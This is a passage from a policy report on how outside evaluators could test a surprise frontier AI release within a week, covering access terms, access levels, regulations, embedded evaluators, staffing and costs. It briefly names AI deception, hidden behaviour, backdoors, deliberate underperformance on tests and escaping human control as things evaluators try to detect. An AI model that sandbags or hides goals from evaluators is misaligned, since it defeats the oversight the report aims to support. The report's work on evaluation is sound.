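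They thought this was a good tradeoff while countries made few reports, since missing a real emergency would be much worse than a false alarm. The tradeoff looks worse when real dangers are rarer. If 5 of every 100 surprise releases were dangerous, a tree with the same error rates would raise about 64 alarms, and only about 5 would be correct. That might be acceptable if each alarm led to three more days of testing, but hospitals would soon stop reading the warnings if each alarm led to a public one.

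Vague questions caused much of the trouble. Answers about seriousness matched the experts' later judgement in only 50% of events, compared with 81% for answers about international spread. Evaluators would do better to set measurable thresholds, such as one complete network attack in ten attempts, than to ask "is this model dangerous?"

### What the first report must say

Readers of the first report need to know what the evaluators tested, what they didn't test, how sure they are and when they will publish more. In their preliminary report on Kimi K3, the institutes were open about their uncertainty, but they gave no date for an update and didn't list the dangerous domains they had left out. Readers could easily have taken the lack of any mention of biology as good news.

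"We cannot rule it out" is honest but needs an explanation, because it is also true of any untested model. OpenAI said it about Astra without publishing any scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the model was to the threshold. A report should use different words for dangers the evaluators found, dangers they looked for but didn't find, and dangers they didn't look for.

For Heron, a report on 10 May might read:

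> The institute tested Heron 1.0 on the company's own service, with its safeguards on. Heron completed an attack on a small, undefended test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The best earlier open-weight model completed none. Heron is probably better at such attacks than earlier open-weight models, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. It did not refuse any of 20 hacking tasks. Heron scored below the threshold for concern on written biology questions. The institute has not tested practical laboratory help, chemical weapons or deception. On 7 May the institute asked the company to delay publishing the weights, which are due on 13 May. The company has not agreed. Hospitals and banks should install overdue security updates now. The institute will publish an update on 17 May and a full assessment by 2 June.

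This conclusion is only probable because, even if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split as uneven as three successes to none about one time in five. Such a split is enough evidence to ask hospitals to install updates they already needed, but not to ask them to disconnect their networks.

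## What access must be agreed before the release?

A plan for the first week is useful only if the evaluator can use the model on the first day. For an open-weight model, the evaluator needs the files and enough computers to run them. For a closed model that hasn't launched, the developer has to decide who can test it, which version they get, how heavily they can use it and what they may publish. If the two sides only start discussing these terms when the model appears, they may not agree before it launches.

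### What the two sides have to settle

| Matter | What they have to decide |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | who may know about the model, and who may see the private tests |
| Publication | who reviews the report, what they may remove and how long they may take |
| Accounts | how many people can connect, and how many tokens a minute they can use |
| Versions | whether the evaluator gets a copy without safeguards, and how close it is to the released model |
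| Reasoning | whether the evaluator can read the model's full working or only a summary |
| Internal information | which documents and test results the developer will share |
| Liability | who is responsible if a test harms somebody |

Confidentiality terms have to protect both the developer and the evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In return, the developer needs to promise not to keep the evaluator's private tests or train on them. The lack of such a promise probably limited the testing of Kimi K3.

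Publication terms can add as much time as the testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave several companies a week's notice of the draft and made minor edits after they commented. A week is reasonable for a long report, but the same notice period would extend a seven-day evaluation of a surprise release to fourteen days. One day should be enough for a company to review a page of hacking scores.

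METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option" and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced some of these choices. An evaluator negotiating days before a launch would have even less power to refuse a company's terms.

The developer and the evaluator must agree on liability before the release because a test can affect outsiders, as AISI's hacking tests did in 2026. If that happened during a hurried test without a contract, they would have to work out who was responsible while also trying to stop the damage.

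Recent negotiations give some idea of how long this can take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI signed its first agreements 65 days later, on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz. Those agreements cover much more than a week with one model, so a simpler contract should be faster to negotiate. But METR, one of the four organisations that signed, had been testing OpenAI's models since at least 2024. A developer and an evaluator that had never worked together would have more to settle.

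Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that the talks were being held up because Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish and feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would be awkward in an emergency, because few people can do this work and the surprise release might come from a company they are barred from. One person familiar with past dealings said that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

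Suppose an evaluator gets eight days with a model and spends three on the contract, one on opening accounts and one on checking its set-up. That leaves three days for testing, but ten attempts at The Last Ones could take three and a half days at 200,000 tokens a minute. If the contract had been signed and the accounts opened before the eight days began, the evaluator would have seven days for testing.

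Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually share non-public information under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so evaluators can't easily copy each other's contracts. They also point out that companies routinely give secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. A standard contract for AI evaluation therefore seems feasible, and the developer could sign it months before it has a model to test.

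### How much access is enough?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below. The paper gives no set-up times, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on what each kind of access requires.

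| Level | Access to the model | What it helps an evaluator find | Could the developer provide it within a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read the full reasoning, turn filters off, use earlier checkpoints and a version trained without refusals | Obvious weaknesses, some jailbreaks, abilities hidden by refusals | Mostly, if those versions already exist |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See the probability of each token and the filters' responses, change how the model picks its words, train it further | Rare answers, abilities that prompting misses, specific gaps in the filters | Probabilities and filter responses perhaps, further training probably not |
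| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the model's internal activity, inspect the filters directly | Hidden behaviour, backdoors, signs of deliberate underperformance | Probably not, unless the evaluator already works inside the company |

AL1 includes several things that an ordinary customer doesn't get. If a model fails a hacking task, its reasoning may show whether it tried and failed or declined to help. A version trained without refusals is even more useful, because the evaluator can measure the ability directly. But the developer must have made and kept such a version and have spare computers to run it on, so there is good reason to ask about it before there is a model to test.

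AL1 includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of the safeguards and how well they work, and statements about the company's own tests. Some of these statements can be very short. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A developer could give an evaluator the same kind of yes-or-no answer on the first day of a surprise release, although the evaluator would have to trust that it was true.

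AL2 could save time in some tests. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a "yes", since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If the evaluator can see the probability of each token, a single query shows the 0.1% chance. For a longer answer, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this gives only the chance of that exact wording. A model that reasons before it answers may also give a different probability each time, so the evaluator must still repeat the question. Token probabilities would help most with question benchmarks and tests of refusals, and very little with a 32-step attack on a network.

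Fine-tuning, or further training, can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify. It would therefore have been useful for evaluating Kimi K3 in the eleven days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, because evaluators could have tried what attackers would soon be able to do. But the developer's training system must work with the new model, which is harder to arrange in a day than a higher usage limit.

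AL3 is most directly relevant to evaluation awareness, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. This may be changing, since OpenAI's four assessors include the interpretability company Goodfire. Evaluators can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading the weights, but they may know very little about how the developer trained it.

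The scheme's weak point for a surprise release is time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1, the lowest level, as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet their table gives it at least 20 business days, the same as AL2. By that standard, an evaluator with only a week doesn't reach even AL1, however good its access to the model. Charnock and colleagues also suggest treating their taxonomy as a menu, which suits an emergency better.

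For a one-week evaluation, the evaluator should probably ask for high usage limits, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the model's full reasoning, token probabilities and the list of known weaknesses. It could go without detailed information about the training data, because nobody would have time to use it. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short window, as Charnock and colleagues note, but evaluators also need time to use that access.

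Developers have reasons to hesitate. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. White-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, recording what evaluators do, setting accounts to expire and appointing one employee to handle requests. They think developers could easily provide AL2 today. That seems right for a planned release, but a developer setting up these protections for the first time in launch week will probably offer less.

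### What existing rules guarantee

Several laws and agreements touch on outside testing, but they leave large gaps.

| Rule or agreement | Outside access before a surprise launch? | Covers a developer that has signed nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Usually, with exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act | Not automatically, but officials can demand access | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
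| AEF-1 standard | Only where both sides adopt it | No |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Yes, by voluntary cooperation | No |
| California's AI law | No | Yes, if the developer is large enough |
| White House Accord | A general pledge to use outside evaluators | No |

The EU's code is the most specific, giving 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most testing methods and most systemic risks (roughly, large-scale dangers to society). It doesn't require a developer to announce a model in advance, so evaluators could spend a month testing one in private before its release surprises the public. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to an acceptably safe one, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when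 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signing the code hasn't always led to long access windows. Anthropic signed in 2025 and gave UK AISI three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company may still have complied by relying on an exception or on other evaluators, but outsiders can't easily tell.

The code is also useful after a launch, because developers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, including the reasoning, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. The developer chooses the evaluators from those who apply, so an evaluator should apply before an emergency. The exemption for similar models applies here too.

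A developer that has not signed the code must still obey the AI Act if it offers its model in the EU. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. It must first consult a board of national representatives, so this power suits an investigation better than a test in launch week. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer, and Meta had refused to sign. The Act may therefore matter more than the code for companies such as Moonshot.

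AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. It calls for giving evaluators enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and recommends sharing system prompts, internal results and known weaknesses where relevant. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. Even so, a developer and an evaluator that have both adopted AEF-1 have less to negotiate.

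The government institutes have had the best access. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, and UK AISI works with both companies too. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies have given the two institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' design, scores and documented weaknesses. This material, which an ordinary customer would never see, saves evaluators from guessing where to look. But these arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill and don't help with a developer that has no agreement.

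California's law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to involve them. An evaluator could learn from such a disclosure that no outsider had tested a new model, but only once the model was released.

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is vaguer. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That could mean employee-like access or a short test through an ordinary account. Since either could satisfy the pledge, evaluators would find it hard to rely on in an emergency.

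*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a simpler rule for benchmarks, under which companies would submit a checkpoint at least a week before launch and an outside auditor would commit to publishing the results on launch day. The checkpoint would have to be very close to the released model, which is difficult to verify, according to the proposal. A week is much less than the EU recommends, but it would be long enough for the quick tests. The proposal depends on companies agreeing to take part.

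### Evaluators inside the company

The strongest form of prior agreement is to have evaluators already working inside the developer. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

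Some kinds of surprise release would hardly affect an embedded team, because it would already have accounts and know the company's systems, and it might have been using the model for weeks. Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

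It is harder to agree on what the team may tell outsiders and when. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. Quarterly reports would be too slow for a surprise release, so the urgent procedures matter most. The agreement should name the officials an evaluator may call and list the findings that justify a call. Otherwise, the team could know that a dangerous model was about to launch but not be allowed to warn outsiders.

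Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

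The older terms were formally stricter. When METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto the whole review or redact any of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, but those reviewers had worked only from the company's own report, while the later team saw much more information that a competitor would want. Deeper access will probably lead to heavier redaction, even when the company is acting in good faith.

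METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Every agreement should include this right so that readers can judge how much they are taking on trust. Redaction may be less of a problem for a surprise release, because a statement that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts reveals few trade secrets.

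OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In an emergency, the delay could do more harm than the redactions. If a company gets a two-week delay to fix a problem but launches the model in one week, the public will use the model for a week before learning of the problem. The parties could agree to delay urgent findings by at most a day or two, and to allow longer delays only for details that would help an attacker.

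Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements. But he argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said they fulfilled its commitments under the Accord, but it did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz found the claim about the Accord plausible. The agreements can fulfill the Accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the Accord seems to require much less than Altman promised. The fairest way to judge OpenAI will be by whether the next phase widens the access.

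Evaluators had already set out what they wanted. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They asked for five things:

- evaluators that are independent of the companies, control their own reports and accept no payment that depends on their findings
- several organisations with different expertise, free to disclose where they disagree
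- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, except to customers' data

These conditions might not have prevented the redactions in METR's November report, because the letter allows redaction to protect critical intellectual property. But the time limit could let outside researchers check METR's reasoning later, since evidence that would help a competitor today may be harmless in a year.

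Some critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of a company that can end their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The comparison with bank examiners overstates evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

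This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using it as a source of information, which is what a government mostly needs in the first week. METR can report that a model is dangerous without having the power to stop its launch, as long as the company can't silence it. A government would still be wise to have its own institute repeat the most important tests.

Even a fully independent team with full access may not be able to answer the question. It could read every internal document about a model and still have no reliable way to test whether the model would deceive its users. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that the new access to companies' operations produces useful results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests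 as well as access.

Apollo Research and Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, disagree about how evaluators should use their access. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Cotra thinks it is too early for that. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies don't yet make claims that anyone can cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence itself published, so that many people can debate what it means.

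For a surprise release, the better approach depends on the danger. Apollo's method should work well for hacking, because an evaluator can test in days whether the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Cotra has in mind claims like "the model isn't pursuing hidden goals". For those, an evaluator with a week would do more good by publishing transcripts of odd behaviour than by giving a verdict.

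Surprise models can also come from companies that have no embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI already had long relationships with outside testers when they invited METR in. A team in San Francisco can't do much about an unexpected model from a company in Beijing, or from a new company that nobody was watching.

### Evaluators without an agreement

After a public launch, anyone can open an account and start testing. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Under the radar?* (2024) that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. These evaluators also work under terms written for ordinary customers, which commonly forbid the attempts to write attack code or get round safeguards that an evaluation requires.

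*Safeguarding third party AI research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains that companies can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block requests that could expose safety problems. A good hacking test looks like an attack, so a company may suspend an evaluator by mistake. If that happens on the third day of a week-long evaluation, the evaluator could lose the remaining four days to an appeal. A researcher who expects to lose an account may also avoid the most revealing tests.

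A safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It needs to protect them from both lawsuits and losing their accounts. Participants in a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for such protections. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create them, but only for evaluators who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. A researcher whose careless test damaged a hospital's network should still be liable for the damage.

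Developers that sign the EU's code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse personal data, disrupt the service or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's policy on disclosing weaknesses. That policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who signs up as a customer on launch day may have no protection. A delay of 30 business days, about six weeks, is also far too long for an urgent warning about a model already in use.

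Even a law that stops developers from suing evaluators can't easily stop them from closing evaluators' accounts, especially if the developer is a foreign company. Developers could solve most of this problem by registering evaluators in advance and exempting their accounts from automatic suspension. Registration would also make it easier for a developer to give evaluators a safer version of the model than the public gets. Evaluators could check for this by running the same sample of harmless tasks through a registered account and an ordinary one. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, they would have reason to distrust the results from the registered account.

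## Who would do the work, and what has to be kept ready?

Signed agreements don't help if everyone who could run the tests is busy. In November 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models within two weeks of each other. In *A Frontier Fortnight*, the testing company Irregular says Anthropic used its scoring system for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI cited its simulated networks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a surprise model had appeared in the same fortnight, Irregular, one of the few companies able to test its hacking ability, would already have been working for two of its developer's competitors.

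### Existing capacity

UK AISI is much larger than its American counterpart. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million because it also counts a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on computers.

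The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, partly for tests of hacking, of chemical and biological threats, and of Chinese models (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP estimates that $28 million is about enough for basic evaluations, and that doing everything the government has asked of CAISI would take $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

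The United States has a second public evaluator, the National Security Agency (NSA). A June 2026 executive order told the government to build a classified test of hacking ability. If a model passes the threshold, officials ask for access up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners. Outsiders can't judge how fast or good this testing is. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

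The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, and it has some testing experience. It was one of three bodies that ran the hacking tests in a 2025 international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It also gets technical assistance from METR.

The private evaluators are more specialised, and some domains have far more cover than others:

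| Domain | Main outside evaluators | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI, CAISI, NSA, Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Epoch AI's index | Good |
| Deception and other misconduct | Apollo Research, AISI, METR | Several teams, but slow and unsettled methods |
| Autonomous AI research | METR, AISI | Thin |
| Biology | SecureBio, AISI | Thin |
| Chemistry | AISI, CAISI with the company Scale AI | Thin |
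| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Government departments | No private specialist among these evaluators |

In hacking, four of these bodies published results or rankings for GLM-5.3 within about eleven weeks of its announcement, so readers could compare them. More than one body sometimes tests for misconduct too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that both AISI and Apollo tested early versions of an Anthropic model for misalignment in 2025. Biology testing is much easier to disrupt. Three biologists did all of SecureBio's questioning of GPT-5.5 by hand, and if two of them had been away that week, much of this work would probably not have happened.

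Private evaluators mostly specialise in what developers ask for. OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming among the areas where it uses independent evaluators. Few companies would pay to keep a nuclear specialist on standby, and much of the relevant knowledge is classified. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in this area with the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security.

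### What the evaluators need besides people

An open-weight model of several trillion parameters won't fit on an ordinary server. Stored at 8 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The chips also need room for the record of every task in progress, so a team might want 32 chips, in four servers of eight. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 30 chips.

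On these machines, the evaluator has to keep a model that is attempting cyberattacks off the real internet, as AISI learned in August, and keep outsiders away from the private tests and any dangerous answers. Setting up this security takes much longer than renting the chips. AISI's supercomputer access helps only if AISI has already arranged to run hacking tests there.

A new model may also need new software before it will run. Once it runs, a common testing framework lets the team use its existing tests without rewriting them. AISI offers its framework, Inspect, for free, and Singapore has one called Moonshot, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi. Both frameworks come with many public benchmarks.

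Private tests are harder to get. Scale AI and CAISI released one for chemistry, DualChem, in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, such as designing and making molecules. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale has kept the questions private and has tested about 30 models. The models average about 50%, and the top score is about 67%.

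DualChem is close to what an evaluator would want on the first day of a surprise release. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is just under four points either way, and 30 older models are available for comparison. But it can't show whether a novice could carry out the chemistry in a real laboratory. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and this first test came out 20 months later.

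Tests also become too easy as models improve. IFP's expectation that evaluation suites will last for many years before they need major updates looks too optimistic for hacking. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was beating AISI's hardest range every time. Cisco told Axios that it had built its own benchmark because no existing one could properly measure its new security models. A standing pool therefore needs people who build harder tests all year.

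Each new test then needs baseline results from older models. AISI has 96 single-skill hacking tasks but used only 70 in its July comparison, because it needed tasks that let it compare models over time. Evaluators should run new tests on older closed models before their developers retire them.

Some staff need security clearances, especially those who work on biology and hacking. An uncleared biologist may not be allowed to read the intelligence that explains which step of making a weapon is hardest. Clearances usually take months, so a government can't wait until launch week to start the process.

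### The cost of one week

Suppose a government wants 20 people for a week: four to install the model and keep it running, five to test hacking, four for biology and chemistry, four for safeguards, and three to analyse the results and write the report. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year, the week would cost about $135,000.

The testing itself is cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for a range run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs on each of two ranges would cost about $1,700. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task on the single-skill tasks that it and GLM-5.2 both solved every time. If every attempt cost that much, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $5,300, though harder tasks would probably cost more.

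An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on rented chips pays for the chips rather than for tokens. The table uses a rental price of $5 to $10 per chip per hour and includes $13,000 for a closed model's other tests and for failed runs.

| Item | Closed model, on the developer's service | Open-weight model, on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 staff for a week | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| 20 range runs | $1,700 | in the rental |
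| 350 attempts at single-skill tasks | $5,300 | in the rental |
| Other tests and failed runs | $13,000 | in the rental |
| 32 chips for 168 hours | none | $27,000 to $54,000 |
| Total | $155,000 | $162,000 to $189,000 |

Staff account for 87% of the cost for the closed model and at least 71% for the open one. Chips would cost more than staff only if the rental price reached $25 an hour. Tokens would cost more than staff if the new model were about seven times as expensive as Opus, which is possible for the strongest models, or if the team ran far longer tests.

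An evaluator could save money by paying a hosting company per token. AISI estimated that twenty range runs would then cost about $920 for GLM-5.2 and $24 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It based those estimates on the developers' advertised prices but did not use the developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed. But the hosting company could see the private tests.

These costs do not include building the tests. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that unpublished software flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, a hacking test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million, several times the cost of the whole week's response. The test might not last long, because each flaw stops being useful for testing once the software's maker finds and fixes it. An evaluator that kept the flaws secret to protect its test would leave the software's users exposed.

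One AI company told Canal that there was no need to buy flaws, because its model could find new ones by itself using the open internet. That would be cheaper, but a test built from those flaws would probably favour the company's model. It would also be risky to give a model internet access and let it look for weaknesses in real software.

### Three ways to organise the pool

A government could give the whole job to one public body, keep outside organisations on retainer, or have several teams test the same model in parallel.

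| | One government body | Organisations on retainer | Several teams in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if it has enough staff | Fast only if members can drop other work | As fast as the quickest team, but slower to agree |
| Independence | From developers, yes; from politicians, doubtful | Depends on who else pays them | Strongest, because no single sponsor controls every result |
| Conflicts of interest | Pressure from ministers | Many members also work for developers | The same, but easier to notice |
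| Duplicated work | Little | Little, if somebody divides the tasks | A lot |

A single body avoids most negotiation over who does what, and everybody knows where to look for the result. But relying on one body can be risky, as recent events at CAISI show. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The government has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or toned-down findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

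It's also unclear what CAISI may publish. On 26 June Budd (2026), a US senator, asked the White House about reports of an order to stop the centre publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI then published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but in November the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) reported that it had stopped publishing. All three models are Chinese, so the restriction may apply mainly to American ones. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. A pool that depended on CAISI alone could test a surprise American model in a week and then be unable to tell hospitals what it had found.

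The NSA's role raises a different problem, because its director both sets the standard for the classified hacking test and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

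These centres would be good candidates for a retainer, especially for classified work. They are independent of developers but not of the government, since the Defense Department funds them. The proposal concedes that adding an assessor takes time. A one-week evaluation would leave no time to review the NSA's finished work, so the centre would have to run some of the tests itself.

A retainer should commit organisations to releasing their specialists when needed, since outbreak rosters show that employers often can't release people at short notice. The contract could require each organisation to supply named specialists within a day, keep its tests current and run them on every major new model. Paying 20 specialists for a fifth of their time would cost about $1.4 million a year at IFP's rate. Some of them would have to delay a paying developer's launch to drop their other work, so the contract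 would have to settle in advance which job comes first.

Conflicts of interest are the main weakness of a private roster. Irregular has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR has received access and free tokens from several developers. An evaluator may go easy on a customer's surprise model, and it may look biased when testing one from that customer's competitor, even if it isn't. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient evaluator, and observe a waiting period when staff move between developers and evaluators. In an emergency, the organiser could also avoid assigning evaluators to their own customers' models, but this requires more than one evaluator in each domain, which biology may not have.

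Parallel teams can catch each other's mistakes. If each of two teams had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 4% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they use the same tests, because a flaw in a test would mislead both. With a closed model, teams that share one rate-limited connection also slow each other down. Open-weight models don't have this limit, so parallel testing suits them better.

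A mixture would probably work best. A public body would lead and publish, and organisations on retainer would cover the domains where it is weak. A second team would repeat only results that could trigger a public warning. Repeating ten range runs is worth the effort if it catches a false alarm before it reaches thousands of organisations. The outside teams should keep the right to publish their own findings, so that a government can't suppress an awkward result by silencing its own institute.

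### Who pays, and what people do between emergencies

Public money is the obvious source for a service that mostly benefits the public. IFP suggests that Congress raise CAISI's budget directly. Until then, other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff, which IFP considers only stopgaps. IFP also supports a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund CAISI. That would bring in money faster, but some of it could come from the companies whose models CAISI tests.

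Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could face this problem. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's announced job is to use AI to detect biological threats, so taking credits from AI companies makes sense. But the lab would be a poor choice to judge whether one of those companies' models was too dangerous to release.

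Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore ways of paying evaluators that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. All large developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that somebody else distributes. The tokens for a week of testing probably cost around $20,000, so in an emergency a government could simply buy them for every evaluator in the pool. That would remove one reason to accept favours from developers, but it wouldn't get evaluators early access, which matters more.

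Keeping 20 people only for emergencies would cost $7 million a year, or about $1.2 million per response if there were six surprise releases a year. But evaluators have plenty to do between emergencies, such as building harder tests, running baselines and evaluating ordinary releases, which takes the same skills as evaluating a surprise one. CAISI has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI systems that the US government buys, according to NIST.

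Staff may still leave for better pay. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more to compete with industry. If a pool loses the two people who understand its cyber range, it may take months to recover, no matter how much money it has left for computers.

### Exercises

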